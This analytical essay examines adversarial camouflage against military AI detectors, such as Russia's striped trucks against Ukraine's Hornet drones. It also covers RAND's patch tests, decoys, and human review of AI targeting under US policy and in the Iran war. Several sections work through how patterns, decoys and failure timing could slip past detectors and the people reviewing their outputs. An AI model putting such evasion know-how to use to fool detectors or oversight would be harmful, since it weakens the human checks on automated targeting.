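On this evidence, a person probably approves most Hornet strikes, although nobody outside Ukraine's forces can check. That weakens the case for garish paint, but an operator who approves every strike may still not watch all the video. The officer says the software lets his unit launch several drones at once. If one operator supervises them all and waits for red squares, a truck that never gets one may pass unnoticed. Newdick also presumes the paint is meant for this search phase, not the final dive.

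After the operator has selected a truck, the paint protects it less, because the drone then only has to follow the same object from one frame to the next. Bold stripes might even make that easier.

### When stripes do more harm than good

Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even remotely through a sensor, because a striped truck is far more conspicuous than a plain one. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian aviation expert who works for a defence company, similarly says in 24 Канал's *Помогают украинским дронам* (2026) that the pattern shows up very clearly against summer greenery.

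This objection is serious, but its strength depends on what the operator would have done about a plain truck. A dark green KAMAZ on an open road in daylight isn't hidden either. If the operator would have recognised and struck it anyway, the stripes left its owner no worse off on that occasion.

Suppose a person watches the video and decides alone on a share *q* of the drones' passes, and the detector decides alone on the rest. Let *r* be the detector's recall for plain trucks and *r*′ its recall for striped ones, and let *h* and *h*′ be the person's chances of recognising each as a target. The paint makes the truck safer when

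$$(1-q)(r-r') > q(h'-h)$$

The left side is the protection gained when the software decides, and the right side is the risk added when a person does. Suppose, using invented values, that the detector recognises the plain truck with probability 0.9 and the striped truck with probability 0.5, while a person recognises them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.95. The stripes then help as long as a person watches fewer than about 62 per cent of passes. If the person would have recognised the plain truck 90 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to about 89 per cent.

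Stripes can therefore be worth having even on a road where Ukrainians often look, if the paint confuses the detector and the plain truck was already easy to recognise. They are a worse choice where a plain truck might pass for a civilian one. An operator who hesitates over a green truck in mixed traffic has no reason to hesitate over a striped one, since nothing else on the road looks like it. This calculation also leaves out what happens once Ukraine starts looking for stripes.

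### No published hit rates

Neither side appears to have published hit rates for striped trucks by early December 2026, so nobody can put real numbers into that inequality. Ukrainian commanders have been dismissive. On June 3, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, promised to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. A Slovak report, ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), quotes him at greater length, saying that the paint will in no way prevent his forces from destroying the vehicles. He gives no figures, and he is talking about whether Ukraine can destroy a striped truck, which it could do by having a person pick it out, rather than whether the software finds one unaided.

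Other reports about the Hornet do not answer the question. A Russian Telegram channel credited it with a success rate above 80 per cent, but that figure covers all its targets. The Azov officer said in June that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but the first pictures of the paint were then less than two weeks old. Hornet attacks were still going on in December, when the Russian military channel Звезда (2026) showed a Hornet that a machine-gun crew had shot down on a supply road. That does not show that the stripes had failed, because Ukraine would keep attacking even if the stripes saved one truck in five.

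Videos of strikes can't settle the matter either. Units publish videos of the trucks they hit, so the trucks that the software overlooked are missing. Footage of a burning striped truck would show that the paint does not always work, but if an operator had chosen the target, it would be weak evidence about the detector. A useful comparison would need complete recordings of flights over striped and plain trucks on similar roads, and a record of which trucks the software marked before anyone intervened. Ukraine may have such recordings, but it has good reason to keep them secret.

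### Tyres on bombers

Russia had already tried a conspicuous change to expensive equipment. From about August 2023, crews laid old tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers and strike aircraft. TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were probably meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with a stored picture of the target.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the tyres as an example in a talk about AI and data. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of TWZ's theory. Her remark is good evidence that the trick can work on software, since someone in her job would probably know. But she didn't say it works on all models, and she gave no failure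 rate and named no weapon. Her remark also supports the theory about Russia's intent without documenting it, because she described the tyres' effect on software and not Russia's reasons for using them.

In a satellite picture of the Engels-2 air base from August 2023, a Tu-95MS bomber is still recognisable to people despite the tyres on its wings and fuselage. The tyres attracted attention and, according to RFE/RL, baffled observers at the time. This probably did Russia little harm, because the presence of a large bomber at a known base is no secret, and an analyst who has already chosen it as a target won't change their mind because of the tyres. After launch, a self-guiding missile operates without an analyst.

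The bombers are therefore a better example than the trucks of a case where appearance doesn't matter, because people had finished their part before the tyres had to work. A Hornet operator may still be looking at a truck on the road.

### Marines under a cardboard box

The clearest demonstration comes from a test in which participants had to fool only a robot, not a human observer. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a robot that could detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. A group of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data, then tried to reach and touch it without being detected.

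All eight Marines evaded detection, according to Phil Root, a DARPA official quoted in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another carried a stripped fir tree in front of him. Root could hear the pair under the box giggling the whole way. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider, so there was little else to hide behind.

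The system had learned to recognise people walking and little else. Scharre calls this problem distributional shift, which is what Humphreys means by trucks going "out of distribution". Unlike the truck example, this case has a result, with no detections in eight attempts. It also shows that an attacker may not need a computed pattern or access to the model's code.

A human sentry would surely have noticed a box with Marines giggling inside it. But the contest counted only what the robot detected, so the Marines could be as conspicuous to people as they liked. They clearly meant to fool the robot, since that was the point of the game.

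The Marines did have a large advantage over a Russian truck crew because they had supplied the training data themselves. They knew that the robot had been trained for six days on people walking, and could guess that the data included no somersaults. The crew doesn't know which pictures were used to train the Hornet's detector, or whether someone has since added pictures of striped trucks. The robot was also an early prototype, and Scharre himself warned that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

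## The view that ordinary camouflage and decoys make adversarial patterns unnecessary

The Marines evaded the robot with a cardboard box and no computed pattern. Gilmer and colleagues, and later a team at RAND, argue more broadly that an attacker often has an ordinary method that is cheaper or more effective than an adversarial pattern, and that may also deceive people. If so, an army with nets, barns and inflatable tanks would have little use for a pattern that fools only software.

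### Stop signs and masks

Several papers had described a hypothetical attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars no longer recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtly altered sign takes expertise to make and may not work on the car's actual software. Wind also knocks signs over, so carmakers have to cope with missing signs anyway.

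Hiding a military truck in a barn is like knocking down a road sign so that a car can't see it. Neither causes a recognition error, because a detector is correct to report no truck in a picture of a barn, and the car is correct to report no sign. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if attackers can get what they want without causing an error, research on errors may be missing something important about the system's security. The comparison is limited, though, because knocking down the sign achieves everything the attacker wanted, but a truck can't deliver anything while it is in the barn.

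Their other example is a checkpoint that admits only people on a list, so an intruder has to pass for one of them. Earlier researchers had designed glasses that fool face-recognition software. Gilmer and colleagues think an intruder would rather have a high-quality prosthetic disguise, because a guard may compare the visitor's face with the picture that the system brings up, and only the disguise would pass that check as well. If the guard doesn't make that comparison, the glasses will work as long as they don't look suspicious.

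The stop sign example supports this view mainly on cost, while the disguise example supports it on effectiveness, though a convincing prosthetic face probably costs more than a pair of printed glasses. Ordinary camouflage would make adversarial patterns unnecessary in war only if it were cheap and worked on both people and software.

### What RAND tested

Zhang and colleagues concluded in their 2022 RAND report that an attacker who wants to hide something often has techniques that are less expensive, more practical and more effective than adversarial patterns. Their experiments support this conclusion unevenly.

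In the camera test, a drone flying at up to 400 feet filmed a Jeep driving through desert and foliage. Printed patches were fixed to the Jeep or laid along its route, and the attacker had complete knowledge of the three detectors. Adding patches to image files cut detection to nearly zero, but the printed patches worked only up to a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), because from higher up the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would require a pattern at least the size of a football field, so they rule out patterns for moving vehicles.

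They add that even a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds against a camera recording 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so the failures would more likely come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

These are serious problems for patches, but the drone never filmed the Jeep under an ordinary net, so the test can't show that a net would have done better. A drone that dives at a truck also comes much closer than the aircraft that Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

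Their test of how much an attacker needs to know is less discouraging for attackers than their conclusion suggests. On small pictures of everyday things, an attacker with full access to the model cut its accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 per cent, and an attacker with neither the model nor its training data still cut it to 18 per cent. However, both attackers could change every pixel in the picture, which someone disguising a truck can't do.

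The only direct comparison of an adversarial attack with crude alternatives used voices. Zhang and colleagues altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways, then tested whether software could identify the speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

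Lowering the sampling rate by just 10 per cent badly hurt the software's ability to identify speakers, and people could not hear the difference. This is the best evidence in the report for ordinary methods, but the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the adversarial attack came from research on a different task, transcribing speech. The crude changes also left clear statistical traces, so an enemy who checked for tampering might catch them first. The adversarial recordings were much harder to detect.

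For radar, Zhang and colleagues argue the point without testing it. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from the echoes of its own pulses. An attacker could use a transmitter to insert noise or false objects anywhere in that picture, which could fool analysts and software alike. They see no operational sense in owning such a transmitter and using it only for noise that fools software. They also admit that it might not work, since the attacker would have to track the radar very accurately. (They think less of simple metal reflectors, whose bright spots attract attention.)

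The radar argument is convincing where one method must replace the other. It is weaker for paint, because a truck can be painted with a pattern and also covered with a net.

### Dummies on the battlefield

The war in Ukraine is the best place to look for evidence from practice. Ukraine's software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a Ministry of Defence release that Janes dates to August 10, 2026. The ministry reports that the software detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time.

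Russia's response includes a growing number of dummies. *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (Militarnyi, 2026) summarises an investigation by the British newspaper the Telegraph, which found inflatable aircraft on sale online for as little as a few hundred dollars. A Hornet costs many times as much, so a dummy at that price would pay for itself by drawing a single Hornet. The Chinese manufacturer Gauss also advertises models that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, and inflatable hangars with a heat signature that suggests something is inside. These claims come from the seller, and the more elaborate models presumably cost more.

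Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, puts Russia's imports of inflatable weapons at about 110 million euros. The true figure could be much lower because, as Militarnyi notes, Chinese makers of these decoys use a customs code that also covers sports and tourism equipment.

Decoys can exploit how drone operators search as well as what they see. In December 2026 Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published footage of a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher that Russian troops had left in plain view. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian operators search for the source, and the Russian troops hope they will settle for the first weapon they find. The brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, said that real firing positions are often nearby. He also described a damaged tank that the Russians had made to look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a separate, better-camouflaged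 shelter (Defense Express, *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*). The Ukrainians could report these two decoys only because they had recognized them, so such reports leave out decoys that still work.

Some dummies may be meant mainly to fool software. In Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+ describe mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied territory that imitate the teams that shoot at drones. The analysts think Russia is probably trying to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. They offer no evidence that the mannequins have fooled any drone.

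Nets are harder to interpret. *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor* (Axe, 2026) describes cheap green nylon nets on Russian vehicles as protection that may give a few extra minutes, following the cages and spines that crews fitted earlier. Such a net may also blur a vehicle's outline, but a photograph of one isn't evidence that its owner was thinking about image recognition.

The same approach can fool both people and machines outside visible light, including at radio frequencies, where a printed pattern has no effect. *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the Estonian company Clarum Electronic Systems has presented a decoy called Mockingbird that copies the radio signals of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. If the copy is good enough, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program analyses the signal.

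### What the dummies cost the other side

The clearest prices come from the air war. Russia sends unarmed drones along with armed ones, and some of the unarmed drones carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. Édouard Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post and now runs a decoy company, puts their price below $10,000. A Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) judges a decoy partly by whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver did. The drones did very well by that test until Ukraine developed a $2,500 interceptor drone. A $10,000 decoy that draws only one of these interceptors costs Russia more than it costs Ukraine, though it may still distract the defenders from an armed drone.

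These drones fool radar, so we can learn little from them about image recognition. Maurin acknowledges that he has proposed, but not observed, the effect of decoys on automated classifiers. He also expects a system to label a fake correctly once it has trained on confirmed examples. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that false alarms give the defender material to train on.

Even a dummy that fails to deceive the enemy can make work for them. According to Militarnyi, dummies force Ukraine to do extra checks before it uses scarce precision weapons. None of these accounts gives the share of dummies that software reported as real, or compares dummies with adversarial patterns.

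Even so, dummies should work on detectors. An inflatable tank has the turret, barrel and tracks that a detector learned to recognize from real tanks, so it doesn't need a computed pattern to be reported. It also fools a reviewer at a glance, unlike painted panels that only software takes for a truck. The case against adversarial patterns therefore looks strongest for decoy attacks, which RAND didn't examine.

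Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told the Telegraph that decoys matter more now because constant drone surveillance has made large equipment much harder to conceal. Maurin also thinks concealment alone no longer protects moving forces. If they are right, armies are buying decoys partly because ordinary camouflage isn't enough.

### The case for adding a pattern

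Trucks need paint anyway, so an adversarial pattern that looks like normal camouflage and uses the same paint adds little cost per truck, and the army can spread the cost of the design over thousands of trucks. It can still hide them in barns or under nets. On this view, the RAND comparison presents a false choice, because an army can try a pattern without giving up ordinary camouflage.

The reply depends on the pattern being unobtrusive. The zebra stripes are not, but researchers have made some progress with subtler designs. People in the user study for *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* judged its patterns stealthier than those of rival adversarial methods, but that comparison did not include an army's standard paint.

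A pattern can also reveal the truck to software. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) describes a detector trained to look for adversarial patches. This detector found most patches more easily than the ordinary detector found vehicles, and it did about as well on patches that were not in its training set. Adding one of those patches might therefore have made the truck easier to find. Nets and mud also cover paint, so the pattern may have to go on the net, where folds will distort it.

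A detector may also find a camouflaged vehicle that a person would miss. Ordinary camouflage developed largely to deceive human eyes, and software can examine every frame without getting tired. In Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, the Ukrainian ministry claims that its software can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, in as little as 2.2 seconds. If that is right, an owner who has hidden a truck well from people still has a reason to want something that fools the detector.

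The ministry gives no detection rate for camouflaged vehicles and no comparison with people. Its 70 per cent figure doesn't help much, because the ministry doesn't explain how it counts the targets. If people first mark them in the video, a tank that everyone overlooked isn't in the total. In an earlier statement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine listed tanks camouflaged in forests among the difficult cases on which it was still training the model.

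Researchers have begun to test detectors on ordinary camouflage. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 303 real photographs of military vehicles, 93 of them under foliage, 141 under netting and 69 under multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against more than one kind of sensor. The photographs were taken close up and from the ground, and a person can generally still see the vehicle clearly. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a net confuses a detector, but not whether a detector is better than a person at finding a hidden tank from the air.

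### Where each has the advantage

Much depends on how people and software share the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector has a 90 per cent chance of finding a plain truck and a person has a 70 per cent chance. A pattern cuts the detector's chance to 10 per cent and doesn't affect the person's. A net halves both chances, to 45 and 35 per cent. A patterned net cuts the detector's chance to 10 per cent and the person's to 35 per cent. If the detector and the person make their mistakes independently, the enemy's chances of finding the truck are as follows.

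| | Only the detector looks | Both search all the pictures | A person checks only what the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 90% | 97% | 63% |
| Pattern | 10% | 73% | 7% |
| Net | 45% | 64% | 16% |
| Patterned net | 10% | 42% | 4% |

The camouflage net works better than the adversarial pattern only when a person searches independently. In RAND's scenario, people review positive detections, so the last column applies, and there the pattern does better. That result assumes that the pattern works very well, and the Jeep test suggests that many patterns will not, at least from high altitude. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since a truck under trees is hard for both people and software to see.

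Ordinary methods have a larger advantage when the enemy combines different sensors. A barn blocks the view of both visible-light and thermal cameras, while a printed pattern has no effect on radar. Ordinary methods also work for an owner who knows nothing about the enemy's detector, because no model can recognize a truck that is out of sight. Equipment that can stay in one place, such as a gun between firings, can make full use of these methods.

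A supply truck has to leave the barn that hides it, and a net that blends into a tree line stands out on an asphalt road. A painted pattern stays on the truck as it drives. An adversarial pattern is most likely to be worth adding to a truck on an open road, against a visible-light camera close enough to resolve the pattern and software that searches with little human help.

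## Which images a person sees

When software searches the images first, its reports largely determine which ones a person opens. A pattern that fools the software may therefore prevent a person from seeing a truck they would have recognised at a glance.

*Adversarial AI* (Hinton, 2023), an article for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, imagines an intelligence analyst in an underground command centre reviewing possible targets that software has picked out of millions of drone and satellite frames. A squadron of enemy fighter jets with coloured patches on them is parked on a rural airfield. The software fails to flag the jets, so the analyst never sees them and they go on attacking. The patches could be bright orange and the outcome would be the same, because nobody has a reason to open the frames in which anyone would recognise the jets.

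### The RAND scenario

Zhang and colleagues built their RAND report around a similar scenario. American forces use cameras, radar and communications receivers to look for a valuable piece of enemy equipment. People can examine only a small share of what these sensors collect, so AI systems search all of it and another program combines their detections. Because the target is important, people then review the positive detections to confirm them.

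These reviewers therefore never see a successful evasion, whereas a decoy that fools the software has to fool them too. This requirement for decoys is inferred from the scenario, not a RAND finding, and it holds if the decoy is meant to attract a missile. An enemy might instead want to waste the reviewers' time. According to the report, enough false alarms could overwhelm them until the Americans had to ignore the AI system. For that purpose, a decoy only has to take a while to dismiss. A reviewer would dismiss an obvious painted panel in a few seconds.

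An evasion that counts as a success in an experiment may still put something on the reviewer's screen. In RAND's pictures from about 100 feet, the patches made two of the detectors mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Researchers often score a detector's rectangle by dividing the area it shares with the correct rectangle by the total area the two cover, so if each of the detector's rectangles covered exactly half of the Jeep's correct rectangle, each would score 0.5. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results for the digital patches over required scores from 0.5 to 0.95. A score of 0.5 would meet only the lowest requirement, so the attack would look very effective even though a reviewer would see two rectangles on the Jeep. To keep the picture from the reviewer, the attacker needs the detector to report nothing where the vehicle is.

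### Appearance under each arrangement

The table below shows how the pattern must look if people look only at what the software reports. It covers each combination of three kinds of error and the three arrangements of human control in American policy.

| | A person selects the targets | A person supervises and can stop the weapon | Nobody reviews the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | None while the pattern works. When it fails, looking like a normal army truck keeps the pattern secret, and looking civilian may save the truck. | None while the pattern works, because there is no attack to stop. When it fails, the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor takes the truck for a civilian one. | None |
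| Decoy | It must look like a real target in the picture that the person checks. | It must look enough like a target that the supervisor lets the attack continue. | None |
| Wrong label | None if the software filters out the false label. If the reviewer sees the label, the object must look like the thing it names. | None if the label is harmless, because no attack starts. If the label starts an attack, the object must look like that target to the supervisor. | None |

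If someone also watches the whole video, as a drone pilot might, the cells marked "none while the pattern works" do not apply. The truck then has to look ordinary to that person whether or not the software reports it.

The relevant column can also change during a single attack. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. According to the article, American policy is unclear on whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. If it may, the person who approved the attack saw the tanks in formation, but only software examines the images of each tank among the trees. A pattern on a tank could therefore protect it even if a person would easily notice the pattern in those later images.

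### An example with 100,000 tiles

In an example with invented numbers, a day's aerial photographs make 100,000 small image tiles, 200 of which show one target each. Every target carries the same adversarial pattern, which cuts the detector's recall from 90 to 20 per cent. Reviewers now see 40 targets instead of 180, and 160 go unreported instead of 20.

The reviewers also open a random 1 per cent of the unreported tiles. Each missed target has a 99 per cent chance of escaping this check, so the chance that at least one turns up is

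$$1 - 0.99^{160} \approx 0.80$$

The same calculation works for a day without the pattern, when the detector misses 20 targets through ordinary error.

| | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reported to reviewers | 180 | 40 |
| Targets not reported | 20 | 160 |
| Average number of missed targets in the random check | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Chance that the check includes at least one | 18% | 80% |
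| Chance that it includes two or more | 2% | 48% |

Even this small random check adds a lot of work for its 80 per cent chance of catching at least one truck. If the detector also wrongly reports 1,000 empty tiles, the reviewers already have 1,040 reports to examine, and the check adds about 990 tiles, nearly doubling their work to find one or two trucks. The 80 per cent figure also assumes that they recognise every truck they see. If they would overlook half of them, perhaps because of nets or shadows, the chance falls to 55 per cent.

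Finding one missed truck doesn't reveal an attack, because there is an 18 per cent chance of finding one on an ordinary day. Two or more would be much stronger evidence. A reviewer who finds a missed truck in plain green will probably assume the detector made one of its usual mistakes, at least for the first few days. If the truck is covered in purple swirls, the reviewer can guess at once why the software missed it. Looking ordinary therefore helps an attacker somewhat even when images are checked at random, because people take longer to ask what went wrong.

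The formula assumes that reviewers choose each tile at random. Suppose instead that they open one whole photograph out of 100, each with 1,000 tiles, and that four of the photographs contain all the missed trucks. The work is about the same, but the chance of finding a missed truck drops from 80 to 4 per cent. If they do open one of those four, they may find 40 missed trucks at once, too many to attribute to chance.

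People see the pattern more often through its failures to fool the detector than through random checks. On an average day they see about 42 patterned trucks, 40 of them because the detector reported them. So although a successful evasion doesn't trigger a review, reviewers still see the pattern often when a whole fleet carries it. They would know a garish design by the end of the first day. The pattern would have to cut recall to about 1 per cent, leaving two trucks reported and 198 missed, before random checks showed them as many patterned trucks as the detector's reports do. Few attacks on detectors come close to that, particularly when the designer doesn't have the enemy's model.

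In the example, a single truck repainted for a single journey has an 80 per cent chance of going unreported in any one tile, and perhaps nobody will ever see another like it. But the owner of 200 trucks can be almost certain that reviewers will see some of them.

### A detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's figure of one detection every 3.3 seconds is based on 30 frames a second and a pattern that works in 99 per cent of frames. The pattern then fails in an average of 0.3 frames a second, or about one frame every 3.3 seconds.

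Hinton presents this figure as the finding of an experiment on patches woven into camouflage paint. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such paint. They assumed the 99 per cent, deliberately favouring the attacker. Their wording, "our experiment predicts", makes this an easy mistake.

If errors in successive frames are unrelated, as the calculation assumes, a truck has about a 5 per cent chance of going undetected through a ten-second pass (0.99³⁰⁰).

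The truck's odds improve if failures cluster, as they probably do. Suppose the pattern fails only from certain angles and each failure lasts one second, or 30 frames. If the pattern still works in 99 per cent of frames, failures begin about 100 seconds apart on average, and the truck has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a ten-second pass. A pattern with that success rate per frame can therefore be nearly useless on a short pass or usually work, depending on how its failures are spread over time.

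Clustering doesn't always help the truck's owner, though. If software reported every single-frame detection, a detector that mistakenly detected a truck in one frame in 1,000 would raise 108 false alarms an hour. Suppose the software therefore waits for three detections in a row. If errors are independent, the pattern fails three times in a row about once in a million frames, or roughly once every nine hours of video. If failures last a full second, the software reports the truck about every 100 seconds, just as before. Clustered failures are therefore better for the attacker than scattered ones only if the software doesn't wait, and the attacker usually won't know whether it does.

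Zhang and colleagues imagine a better system, in which a "clever processing algorithm" joins scattered detections into a track of the vehicle. Such a system has to keep its earlier detections, and not all systems do. Their report describes an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds, the car's software changed its label for her at least six times and discarded its record of her movements each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions when a label changes. A pattern might work against a weapon with the original flaw just by making the label switch back and forth between "truck" and "building".

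A reviewer who receives even a single detection can play the surrounding video and watch the truck for the whole pass, including the frames in which the pattern worked on the software. The pattern then has to look ordinary from every angle the drone recorded.

### Other routes to a reviewer

Zhang and colleagues mention luck, spot checks and statistical alerts as ways to discover that an enemy is fooling the software. An alert might compare one day's results with another's. In the tile example, confirmed targets fall from 180 to 40, which is hard to overlook. But if the unit monitors only the total number of reports, including false ones, it sees a fall from 1,180 to 1,040, which the weather could easily cause. Even the fall in confirmed targets might only mean that the trucks had moved, so someone would still have to look at unreported tiles to find out.

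A picture can also go to a person when detectors disagree about it. Adversarial patches tend to work at some image sizes and not at others, so Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each picture and running separate models on the different versions. They expect the combined results either to reveal the object or to be inconsistent enough to trigger a human review. This would change the first row of the table, because a reviewer would still see the truck even if the pattern completely fooled the main detector.

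The same thing can happen with different sensors, depending on how the software combines them. Suppose the truck fools the camera's detector and keeps radio silence, so only the radar reports it. If the software takes a majority vote among the three sensors, it drops the report and nobody looks at the picture. If one detection is enough, a reviewer will probably open the camera's picture to see what the radar found. Zhang and colleagues doubt that majority voting is good enough, since two sensors can fail on the same object. They prefer software that keeps a running model of the objects in an area and matches each new detection to it.

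Some methods of evasion themselves attract reviewers' attention. Zhang and colleagues simulated adding the reflection from a foot-wide metal reflector to vehicles in radar images. The detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects, fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. But much simpler software can find the reflector's bright spot, and the Americans might then send a camera or ask a person to look.

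### What American policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), gives more detail about the operator's equipment than about the operator's work. Trained operators must be able to understand the display easily, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

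The directive's policy section sets no minimum time for looking at a target. It also doesn't require anyone to check pictures in which the software reported nothing. An operator who approves every target can therefore follow the policy without seeing a truck that the software missed.

Under the directive, the armed services must design weapons that use AI to be resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if the expected enemy countermeasures are so different that the old approval no longer covers it. An enemy's new paint could in principle count as such a difference, though the directive gives no examples.

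Weapons don't need this senior approval if an operator selects their targets. Some weapons that an operator only supervises are also exempt, such as those that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The supervisor has to judge quickly, so a decoy might need to look convincing for only a few seconds, and probably on a radar display.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or AI systems that are not weapon systems. It also appears not to cover software that only searches imagery and gives people a list of possible targets, even if a weapon that the directive covers later attacks one of those targets.

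These rules may have changed. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the White House ordered an update to the directive on June 5, 2026. The 90-day deadline passed in early September. Just Security says a natural reading of the 2023 text is that the U.S. military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. It found no reports to the contrary, but no explicit denial from the Pentagon either.

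Congress may add its own requirements. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene, and the system would have to record its target selection data and logic. The draft would also create a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

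Such records would help investigators work out why a weapon attacked a decoy. They would help less with a truck that the software missed, unless they also included what the software evaluated and rejected. A store of known failures can include a missed truck only after somebody discovers the miss. The draft also assigns the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

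### What reporters found in the Iran war

The best-known American system for finding targets is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It looks for possible targets in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

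The Iran war began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven, and 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the same first-day figure from the Washington Post, which attributed it partly to AI.

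A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but a person could have had much longer than that to check each one. If 50 teams had worked around the clock, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war started. How long anyone looked at a picture depends on the number of reviewers and the age of the target lists, and neither figure is public. "Supported" is also vague, because Maven may have found a target in a satellite picture or only put an existing target on a commander's map.

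Several accounts nevertheless suggest that people struggled with the pace. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) that witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. These accounts offer judgements about the risk of hurried approval without measuring it.

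The worst known case is the strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) described how the strike had raised doubts about AI in targeting. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by then, so AI's role was still unresolved.

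If Bloomberg and Petraeus are both right, a person approved a false target even though no enemy was trying to deceive them. Public accounts of Minab don't describe what the person who approved the strike looked at. According to the table, a decoy must look like a target "in the picture that the person checks", but a person can approve a target after checking an old picture, a map reference or very little. A decoy's maker can't count on such carelessness, but human approval may be a weaker obstacle than it sounds.

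For evasion, it matters most whether anyone in Iran was checking the pictures in which the software reported nothing. The published accounts are about the targets that Maven helped find. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Commanders who already have more targets than their analysts can comfortably check have little reason to assign any of them to pictures with no reported targets.

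## Whether a pattern can look ordinary and still fool a detector

An army that paints its whole fleet in one adversarial pattern should expect reviewers to see it, so it needs a texture that they accept as normal paint and that still lowers the detector's score. Several research groups have published designs meant to do both, but they tested these designs far more thoroughly on detectors than on people.

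### How designers keep a texture familiar

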